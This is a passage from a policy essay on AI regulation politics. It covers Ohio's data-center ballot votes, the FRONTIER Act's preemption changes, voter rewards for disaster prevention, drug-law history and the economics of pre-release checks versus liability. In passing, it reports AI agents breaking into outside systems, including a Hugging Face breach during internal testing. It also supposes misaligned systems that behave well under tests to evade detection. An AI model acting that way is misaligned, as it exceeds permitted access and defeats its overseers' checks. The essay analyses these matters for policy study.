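| Oregon | No data centers above 25 megawatts | 61% |
| Grove City | Require a citywide vote on very large developments | 54.6% |
| Sprigg | Add a zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% |

Outright or partial bans on data centers in Ohio won between 61 and 82 percent of the vote. Measures that only added a review or a further vote did worse, even though they were less restrictive. These measures also covered other large developments, so they may have worried people who had nothing against a new factory or warehouse. The only measure defeated anywhere in the country was similar. Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments in general, including data centers.

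People are most likely to draft a measure and get it onto a ballot where a project has already angered them, so the record of 44 to one doesn't show that nearly every American town would restrict data centers. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 percent of adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57 percent supported legal restrictions. Most of the local bans won a much larger share of the vote.

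The votes also suggest that opposition to data centers extends well beyond Democrats. Every Ohio restriction won a larger share of the vote in its community than Brown won statewide. Unless these communities are much more Democratic than Ohio as a whole, many people must have voted against both data centers and Brown.

### When voters overruled their officials

Several of these votes come close to proving that the public changed policy, because officials had already decided the other way. Wilmington voters reversed rezonings that the city had approved in February. In the village of Ashville, 82 percent voted against the village's agreement with a data center company. Both decisions would have stood without the votes. In most statistical studies of opinion and policy, by contrast, researchers have to guess what would have happened if the public had wanted something else.

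Voters in two Ohio cities also recalled officials, removing them before their terms ended. In Piqua, they recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data center project in November 2025. At least 70 percent voted to remove each of them. In Urbana, 73 percent voted to recall the mayor, Bill Bean.

Recalls can influence officials outside the towns that hold them. A commissioner in another Ohio city who is considering a data center now knows that voters may try to remove her before the next election. Whether the threat lasts will depend partly on how many towns can organise a recall, which takes more work than objecting at a meeting.

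Even a successful ban may not stop the project that prompted it. WVXU expects most projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead. Companies can also look for another town, so the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide ban. It is trying to get a state constitutional amendment prohibiting data centers above 25 megawatts onto the 2027 ballot.

### Why voters won here

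Voters could win on data centers because a ballot measure turns a majority's wish into a local rule without approval from a legislature or any other body that could block it. The question was also simple, and people could judge the likely effects from the size of the building, the noise and their electricity bills.

Opponents of data centers also set the details of the measures. A coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen Ohio communities draft their measures, and nine adopted versions of Conserve Ohio's statewide proposal. A limit of 25 megawatts is as technical as a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but organised residents chose the 25-megawatt limit, and voters approved it without a later negotiation in which companies could raise it. Because residents had found their own experts, companies had less of the advantage in expertise that Culpepper describes.

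But none of these restrictions controls how an AI system behaves. A data center ban doesn't require a developer to test a model, report an incident or withdraw a dangerous system. It applies equally to companies that test their models carefully and companies that don't test them at all, and both can train their next models in another state. If enough communities refused data centers, a shortage of sites might slow the whole industry, but it wouldn't give any developer a reason to make a particular model safer. Angela Huffman, who helped organise opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she doesn't oppose AI in general.

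The industry responded to the votes. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need, and asked lawmakers to set rules. An industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge on transparency and on local power and water supplies. Both addressed the complaints that had appeared on ballots.

Congress had begun to act on electricity costs before the election. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would direct state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bipartisan bill that includes protections for electricity customers,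 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced that bill in September, so the election can't have prompted it, though it may have helped the bill advance.

### Did the election change the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act is a better test of whether the election affected rules for AI systems themselves, because its sponsors published their plans before and after the vote. The preemption clause changed the most.

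| Date in 2026 | Version | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models, for three years |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| November 19 | Planned revision by Representative Lori Trahan | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

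Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the 269-page June draft together. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, who also leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". The group had just begun running ads against preemption in Massachusetts.

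Trahan also faced opposition from her own side. Progressives in Massachusetts criticised the plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also objected to the preemption clause.

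The sponsors then split the draft. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill would have had to go to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act.

That version overrode fewer state laws. It left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and Public Knowledge switched from opposing the plan to supporting it, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. The clause may also have become more durable, since the published summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date, though Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year provision in December.

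The election results can't have caused the July changes, which came more than three months before the vote. The sponsors may have been anticipating the election, but the seven weeks of objections from groups whose support they wanted are a more direct explanation. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't explain the narrowing of the bill either. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach only two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, and they had presumably done most of the rewriting by then. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, did cite the breach as a reason to pass the bill.

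The November revision is more plausibly an effect of the election. Sixteen days after the vote, Trahan published her plan for floor preemption. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that she might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She could consider this because Democrats had won at least 259 House seats and would no longer need Republican votes there. Before the election, a bill without Obernolte would have had little chance in the Republican House.

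Other Democrats had also become more important to the bill's success. Ted Lieu co-chaired the AI commission that had rejected the June draft. On November 9 he said he would oppose any bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18, and Trahan published her plan the next day.

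The election probably changed the bill by changing whose agreement Trahan needed. That would have happened even if voters had chosen Democrats entirely because of prices, so it is much weaker evidence that voters' opinions about AI changed the bill. Trahan had also faced pressure over preemption since June, and may have wanted a floor before she could get one.

### What the bill would require

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each would have to retain a government-licensed independent verification organisation with continuous access to the developer's records.

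This organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

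These duties go further than California's SB 53, but the published summary doesn't include a requirement that developers pass the assessment before releasing a model. The planned revision would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also add audit and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people play only a small part. Judging by Trahan's published plan and the reporting on it, the revision wouldn't require approval before release either.

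### Competing plans in the new Congress

Democrats can start investigating AI companies in January 2027 without the president's agreement, since a committee majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas on its own. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The request might change how companies behave sooner than a bill could, though the companies aren't legally required to comply.

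The House has not settled who would lead this work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

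The FRONTIER Act also faces competing proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, which would be a stronger form of prevention. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing and audits that would set a federal floor. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers when AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. Other Democrats prefer a system of federal charters for AI companies, like the one for banks.

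Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which came just before the bill, began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

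### What still stands in the way

The FRONTIER Act has to start again when the new Congress meets, and by late November Trahan had published only a summary of her revision. The text will have to specify who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast raises. If a state law set a shorter deadline than the federal law for reporting incidents but didn't require an audit, a court could compare the two laws clause by clause and keep the shorter deadline, or compare them as a whole and decide that the state law is weaker.

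Floor preemption may also make the bill harder to pass in the Senate. The July version offered Republicans and companies the same rules in every state in return for developers accepting audits and incident reports. Jay Obernolte's office described the aim as preventing "a patchwork of state regulations". A floor makes the bill more acceptable to Democrats but removes much of what Obernolte wanted from it, because companies would take on the federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws. They would therefore have less reason to support the bill.

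Trahan would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, even if all 56 Democrats supported her. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

President Trump could also veto the bill. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies when the June draft came out, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sponsors could instead attach it to a bill that Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption in 2025.

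## Whether voters reward governments for preventing harm

A senator who helps pass a law on testing AI models can't point to the disaster it prevented. If voters would reward her for acting after a disaster but not for preventing one, she has a reason to wait. Political scientists have studied this incentive mostly with floods, storms and earthquakes, because budgets show how much governments spend before and after them.

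### What relief and preparedness earn at the polls

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. In simplified form, their test was:

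*V* = *a* + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*P* + *b*₄*V*₀ + *e*

*V* is the president's party's share of a county's vote, and *V*₀ is its share in the previous election. *D*, *R* and *P* are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years, on a logarithmic scale. Healy and Malhotra also adjusted for each county's lasting traits and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The estimates therefore depend on whether the party did better in a county when that county received more money than usual.

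Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Presidents seem to have spent accordingly. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties also received 1.8 percent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the last election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern. This favouritism makes the voting result less certain, because if presidents send relief where their support is already growing, it will seem to win more votes than it does. Adjusting for the previous election removes only part of that problem.

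Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the increase saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences keep working for years, the total saving is larger, at about $15 per dollar with 4 percent interest and 6 percent annual depreciation.

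Given the standard error of that estimate, each dollar could plausibly save anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle, or roughly $3 to $27 in total. The next project would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent, but even $3 per dollar would justify spending more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Preparedness Payoff* gives a similar figure of $13 but also counts wider economic costs, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

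### Why voters might ignore preparedness

Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either. This suggests that the problem isn't voters crediting the wrong president, which could happen when a levee proves useful years after the president who funded it has left office. Large projects did no better than small ones, and spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had not heard about the spending. In a later article for Good Authority, a political science website, one of them acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

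They did find a large difference between money paid to individuals and money spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris.

| Type of spending | Estimated effect on the vote | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.522 | 0.129 |
| Relief for shared purposes | −0.051 | 0.160 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.130 | 0.514 |
| Preparedness for shared purposes | −0.101 | 0.087 |

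Voters rewarded only disaster relief paid directly to individuals. They rewarded neither relief for shared purposes nor spending on preparedness, so whether the money was spent before or after a disaster can't alone explain the result. We don't know whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to individuals, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending took that form.

Most ways of correcting AI problems don't pay anyone directly. Withdrawing a dangerous model or fining its developer protects the public in general, much as clearing debris does after a disaster. The closest parallel to a relief cheque would be compensation for victims of an AI failure or for workers who lose their jobs to AI. If the disaster results carry over to AI, politicians have an electoral reason to favour such payments, but no clear electoral reason to prefer withdrawing models over testing them.

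Voters may also be unable to tell how well a government prepared until disaster strikes. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that people can sensibly change their votes after a disaster because it shows them something new about their leaders. A flood isn't the mayor's fault, but it can reveal that she neglected the levees. Likewise, a mayor who maintained them should gain votes when a flood does little damage. Healy and Malhotra looked for this kind of reward but found that past preparedness earned no more votes in counties that later suffered heavy damage than in those that didn't.

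*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters might even punish preventive spending. The voters are fully rational but can't see politicians' motives. These voters know that leaders spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would vote out anyone who spent more.

A simplified example shows how distrust could produce this. Suppose that 80 percent of mayors are honest and fund a flood barrier only if their town needs one, as 30 percent of towns do. The other 20 percent always fund one because their friends get the contract. Voters see the spending but can't judge the need. About 68 percent of the funded barriers are necessary, but only about 55 percent of the mayors who fund one are honest. Voters who want an honest mayor would do better with an untested challenger, who has an 80 percent chance of being honest.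 An honest mayor who wants to keep her job may therefore decide not to fund a barrier her town needs.

AI rules invite similar suspicion. Most voters can't tell whether a testing requirement addresses a real danger or protects large developers from smaller rivals, and a politician might support it for either reason. A disaster would reduce that doubt by showing that the danger was real.

### What people say when prevention is in front of them

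Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that public support for preventing disasters has been underestimated. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent wanted government to prioritize disaster prevention over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned prevention, 30 percent of respondents brought it up in their own words, and 33 percent brought up relief.

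The 2021 survey also described governors seeking re-election who had or hadn't increased spending on prevention and on relief. Respondents read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention still increased support for the governor, by 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

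This seems to contradict Healy and Malhotra, but Gilens and his colleagues told people what the governor had done, whereas real voters often don't know. Relief efforts after a hurricane get far more news coverage than drainage upgrades, so voters could value prevention and still fail to reward it. If so, publicity should help, and there is weak evidence that it does from Project Impact, a federal programme in the late 1990s that involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. The Democrats, who held the presidency, improved on their previous vote share by 1.9 points more in participating counties than elsewhere, though those counties may have differed in other ways.

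Respondents also had no reason, as real voters might, to doubt the purpose of the spending or suspect a favour to a contractor, because the survey defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster". In Gailmard and Patty's theory, that doubt drives voters' behaviour. Respondents also heard about nothing else the imaginary governor had done, which makes it easy to reward a single good decision.

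Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because the votes are real. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums devoted to disaster prevention that state legislatures put before voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that state legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but they do show that voters don't reject it on principle.

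Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found less enthusiasm for preparedness. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and relief. Without further information, the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, so preparedness got a much smaller share than respondents wanted.

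Living through a disaster made no clear difference to how people divided the money, but learning that preparedness works did. Some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than respondents who hadn't read this. In a separate question, more than 30 percent opposed or were indifferent to a local dam that would cost $2 million and prevent $20 million in flood damage.

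For AI, these results suggest that incidents alone may do less to build support for prevention than evidence that a particular test would have stopped them. Such evidence is hard to produce because there is no long record of similar AI disasters from which to calculate savings. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the three researchers who surveyed voters about governors, advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if preventive spending is bipartisan and not wasteful, and if they explain why it is necessary. Voters in both parties support AI rules, but federal preemption has divided the parties' leaders.

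### American drug laws and the deaths before them

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's flavour but not its safety, and no law required safety testing. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only on a technicality: Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Inspectors then tracked down most of the 240 gallons the company had made. This protected patients who hadn't yet taken the drug, and it was possible because the bottles stayed where people had put them and inspectors knew what to look for.

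Reformers had been trying since 1933 to replace the weak drug law of 1906, but their bills focused on labels, advertising and adulterated products. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The disaster therefore helped the law pass and made it more preventive.

Thalidomide had a less direct effect. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the 1938 law to delay approval while she asked for better evidence of safety. Some American women still received the drug in trials.

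Newspapers reported Kelsey's role in July 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal the next month. In October Congress passed amendments that required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. But thalidomide's problem had been safety, which the existing law already covered. Much of the new law came from a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over prices. His bill was in trouble until the scandal gave lawmakers a reason to act, and Congress then passed a version without his main measures on prices.

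Kelsey is a rare example of an official who became famous for preventing harm. Americans could see what she had spared them by looking at photographs of children in Europe. People usually can't make that comparison, and Healy and Malhotra suggest this as one reason voters are indifferent to preparedness. A government that kept out an AI model could benefit in the same way if the model then caused harm only abroad.

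Most disasters don't lead to laws like these. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more disaster damage received no significant increase in preparedness spending. Katrina was an exception. The next year, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, though engineers had warned about the state's levees long before. In New Orleans, concern about flood defences soon fell. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named them among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent of voters called them the top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't account for all of it.

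The drug laws outlasted public attention because Congress imposed a permanent duty on companies and assigned an agency to enforce it. Legislators have to keep approving money for levees, by contrast. Like the drug laws, an AI testing law could outlast public interest in the incidents that prompted it, unless legislators later narrowed it, as Colorado's did with their state's AI law.

### Austria's reactor and Europe's crops

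The public has sometimes restrained a technology before it did them serious harm. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when the government held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to open it. About 50.5 percent voted against. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and the plant never opened.

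The vote wasn't purely about safety, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed, accepted the ban, and won a slightly larger majority in 1979. At least in this case, voters didn't punish a leader for giving up an expensive technology that half of them had wanted.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Nobody had shown that the crops already on sale harmed consumers. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block further approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a modified maize the next year.

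European shoppers had recently learned to distrust assurances about food. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. The halt on genetically modified crops therefore came before any known harm from the crops, but after regulators had failed on a similar risk. It may have restrained the technology without preventing much harm, since later scientific reviews found no evidence that approved modified crops were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

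Opponents in both cases had a legal advantage that supporters of AI model rules lack. An Austrian reactor couldn't start, and a European seed company couldn't sell a new crop, without official permission, so opponents only had to get someone to withhold it. American developers can generally release a model without a licence, so supporters of an approval requirement must get a new law past everyone who can block it. Until they do, companies can keep releasing models.

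Both disputes, like the local votes on data centers, were also about something people could recognise and accept or refuse. Shoppers could avoid modified food without waiting for a law, and supermarkets responded by removing it from their own products. Refusing to use an AI model protects people much less, because a misaligned agent could still break into the computers of their bank or hospital.

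Governments also gave up fairly little by rejecting these technologies. Austria had hydropower and could import electricity, and Europe's farmers could keep growing conventional crops. American companies owned much of the seed technology, so European governments had less domestic industry to protect. The United States is in the opposite position on AI, because the leading developers are American.

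### Government responses to the incidents of 2026

Governments reacted within months to the news that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Their responses differ in whether they are binding and whether they apply before deployment.

| Response | What it does | Legal force | Prevention or correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 29 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | None | Prevention, if companies comply |
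| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, confirmed September 30 | Examines the conduct of leading AI companies | Can lead to binding orders | Mainly correction |
| Australian inquiry | Gathers evidence | None by itself | Depends on what follows |
| Florida's action against OpenAI | Seeks to stop new models that lack independent guardrails | Binding if it succeeds | Prevention |

The accord comes closest to a national preventive measure, since internal controls and audits could catch a problem before a model leaves the company, but it isn't binding. President Trump could announce it immediately and without Congress, which makes it attractive to a politician who wants to be seen acting. Judging by the Reuters/Ipsos poll that followed, it didn't satisfy most voters.

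The FTC's investigation looks mainly at what companies have already done. It may not be a response to the summer's largest incident, the breach of Hugging Face, because Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Investigating past conduct can still prevent some future harm, because FTC settlements often require a company to change its practices and accept outside assessments for years. But a settlement binds only the company that agrees to it, and usually concerns the kind of conduct that was investigated.

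Australia's inquiry could lead to either kind of rule or to none. How much it helps prevent harm depends on whether it explains how the incidents happened and which earlier check would have stopped them. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment suggests that voters would find such an explanation more persuasive than another description of the damage.

None of these measures yet requires every AI company to produce evidence of safety before selling a new product, as Congress required of drug companies in 1938. The AI incidents also mostly harmed companies' computer systems, so unlike the drug disaster, they left no bereaved parents to write to the president and few victims for voters to identify with.

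If a worse incident pushes Congress to act, the bills already proposed will probably shape the result, as Kefauver's did in 1962. Of those, Senator Cantwell's proposal for audits before release is closer to the drug model than the FRONTIER Act is. Congress could also add a stronger requirement at the last moment, as it did after the sulfanilamide deaths, but only if someone has worked out what an AI developer would have to prove.

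## When preventing harm costs less than correcting it

A law that requires tests before release costs every developer something, including those whose systems are safe. Fines and damages cost almost nothing until a system harms somebody. Voters may reward relief more than preparedness, but that doesn't show which approach is worth the money. Economists have studied the choice between prevention and correction for decades, mostly for pollution, dangerous products and road accidents.

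### Safety rules and lawsuits

Safety rules set what a company must do before it acts, while liability makes it pay its victims afterwards. Damages correct harm, but much of their purpose is to prevent it, as the Harvard economist Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. If the only aim were to compensate victims, insurance could do that far more cheaply than the courts.

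Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more about their risks than regulators do. This is a reason to prefer liability, which lets the company decide how much care to take. An AI developer has the training data, the internal test results and the engineers, and a regulator has to ask for them. But a developer can't inspect a model and determine its aims, so it may not know the risk of misalignment either. Some of that risk may also be common to all developers, for instance if a popular training method produces the same fault in all their models. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability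 and Regulation*, considers a case in which only the regulator knows the shared part of the risk. Companies that underestimate it will take too little care even if they expect to pay for every accident. An agency that collects incident reports from all developers, as California's law now provides for, might notice a shared fault before any one company did.

Ability to pay is a more serious problem. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than its assets, however much harm it causes. A leading AI company could pay for a data breach, but probably not for an attack that shut down a country's hospitals. If much of its value came from expected future sales, it would also be worth less after a disaster, when victims sued. Governments can require a minimum level of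 assets, or make another party with some control over the company share its liability. For AI, that party might be a cloud provider or a parent company.

Victims may also never sue. If an AI agent empties somebody's bank account, they might not find out which model did it or who was running it. Courts can make up for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues, damages of four times the harm give the company the right incentive. But a company that can't pay for the harm itself can't pay the higher damages either.

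In Shavell's model, a company under liability chooses the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *P*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *P*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that victims sue, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society would prefer the *x* that minimises *x* + *P*(*x*) × *h*. Suppose that a developer could cause $10 billion of harm, and that if it spends *x* million dollars on care, the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*).

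| Developer's position | Cost it expects after an accident | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and victims always sue | $10 billion | $99 million | 1% |
| Has $2.5 billion and victims always sue | $2.5 billion | $49 million | 2% |
| Has $2.5 billion and victims sue one time in four | $625 million | $24 million | 4% |

A safety rule avoids both problems, because the company has to obey it regardless of its assets or whether anyone sues. But a regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so Shavell assumes that it sets one standard for all, suited to the average. If half the developers could cause $10 billion of harm and the other half only $400 million, the best single standard in this example would require each to spend about $71 million. The safer developers would then spend far more than the $19 million that makes sense for them, and the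 riskier ones would spend less than they should.

Combining liability with a regulatory standard is often better than using either alone. If the riskier developers could pay in full and victims sued three times in four, liability alone would lead those developers to spend about $86 million. The regulator could then lower the standard to $19 million, the level that suits the safer developers. But if the riskier developers had only $2.5 billion, liability would never lead them to spend more than the original standard requires, and the regulator would have to keep that standard.

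The form of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. That is hard to judge for frontier models because developers have no settled standard of care. Negligence also doesn't limit how much of a risky activity a company does. A developer that took due care with each of its AI agents would owe nothing whether it ran a thousand or a million of them, although a million would cause many more accidents.

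Liability initially costs less to run than inspection. Under the negligence rule, courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred (Shavell, 2012), whereas inspectors have to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Only a few companies build frontier models, so inspecting all of them would be cheap compared with, say, inspecting every car.

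Shavell concludes that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. By that reasoning, courts could deal with a chatbot's wrong price quote, while a model that might disable hospitals would need rules in advance. American states have so far weakened both liability and direct rules. California left developers' liability out of its frontier law, and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models.

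### A test for when prevention pays

Shavell's comparison helps a government choose between methods, but it doesn't show whether a particular check is worth having. For a single check, such as an audit before release, a simple test is that prevention pays if

*C* < *e* × *p* × (*D* + *K* + *s* × *L*)

The left side is the cost of the check for each system it covers, and the right side is the loss the check is expected to prevent.

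| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Cost of the check, including delayed benefits and good systems held back | $20 million |
| *p* | Chance that a system is misaligned | 5% |
| *e* | Share of misaligned systems that the check catches | 60% |
| *D* | Damage before anyone detects the problem | $200 million |
| *K* | Cost of the fix | $50 million |
| *s* | Chance that the fix fails | 0 or 1% |
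| *L* | Further loss if the fix fails | $100 billion |

If fixes always work, the check saves an expected 0.6 × 0.05 × $250 million, or $7.5 million. That is less than its $20 million cost, so releasing the system and correcting whatever goes wrong would be cheaper. If one fix in a hundred fails, *s* × *L* adds $1 billion inside the brackets, and the expected saving rises to $37.5 million, almost twice the check's cost. The check breaks even when *s* is about 0.42 percent, or roughly one failed fix in 240.

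Nobody knows the true values, but the formula shows which ones matter. Changing a single value moves the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Failure rate above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42% |
| The check catches 30% of misaligned systems | 1.1% |
| Only 1% of systems are misaligned | 3.1% |
| The check costs $200 million | 6.4% |
| A failed fix costs $1 trillion | 0.04% |

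*C* is easy to underestimate, because a check can delay good systems by mistake. In the example, 95 percent of systems are well aligned. If the check delays one in 20 of those, and each delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits, false alarms alone cost an average of $4.75 million per system checked. *K* is easy to overestimate, because a developer that catches a fault early still has to repair it. *K* should therefore include only the extra cost of repairing the fault after deployment.

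Using a single figure for *e* may hide a bigger problem. A misaligned system that behaves well during tests would be hard to catch and might be hard to correct later for the same reason. If the check catches 60 percent of the systems that a fix would cure but only 10 percent of those that it wouldn't, then with *s* at 1 percent the expected saving falls from $37.5 million to about $12.4 million, which is less than the check costs. A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophes therefore needs to know whether a test catches the worst systems, since a high average success rate could come entirely from catching the easy ones.

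A developer that applied the same test to its own finances would often reach a different answer than society would. Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets and victims would sue successfully half the time. It would pay the whole cost of a fix, half of any ordinary damage on average, and at most $50 billion after a catastrophe. Even with *s* at 1 percent, the check would save the company only about $12 million, so it would refuse to spend $20 million on it, even though the check would save society $37.5 million. This is a reason to require the check by law, or to strengthen liability until the company's expected costs are closer to society's.

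### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Even a project that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test may be worth delaying. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for developments that would permanently destroy a natural area. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but it can't undo the development. If the government may soon learn how valuable the area is, keeping the choice open has value in itself.

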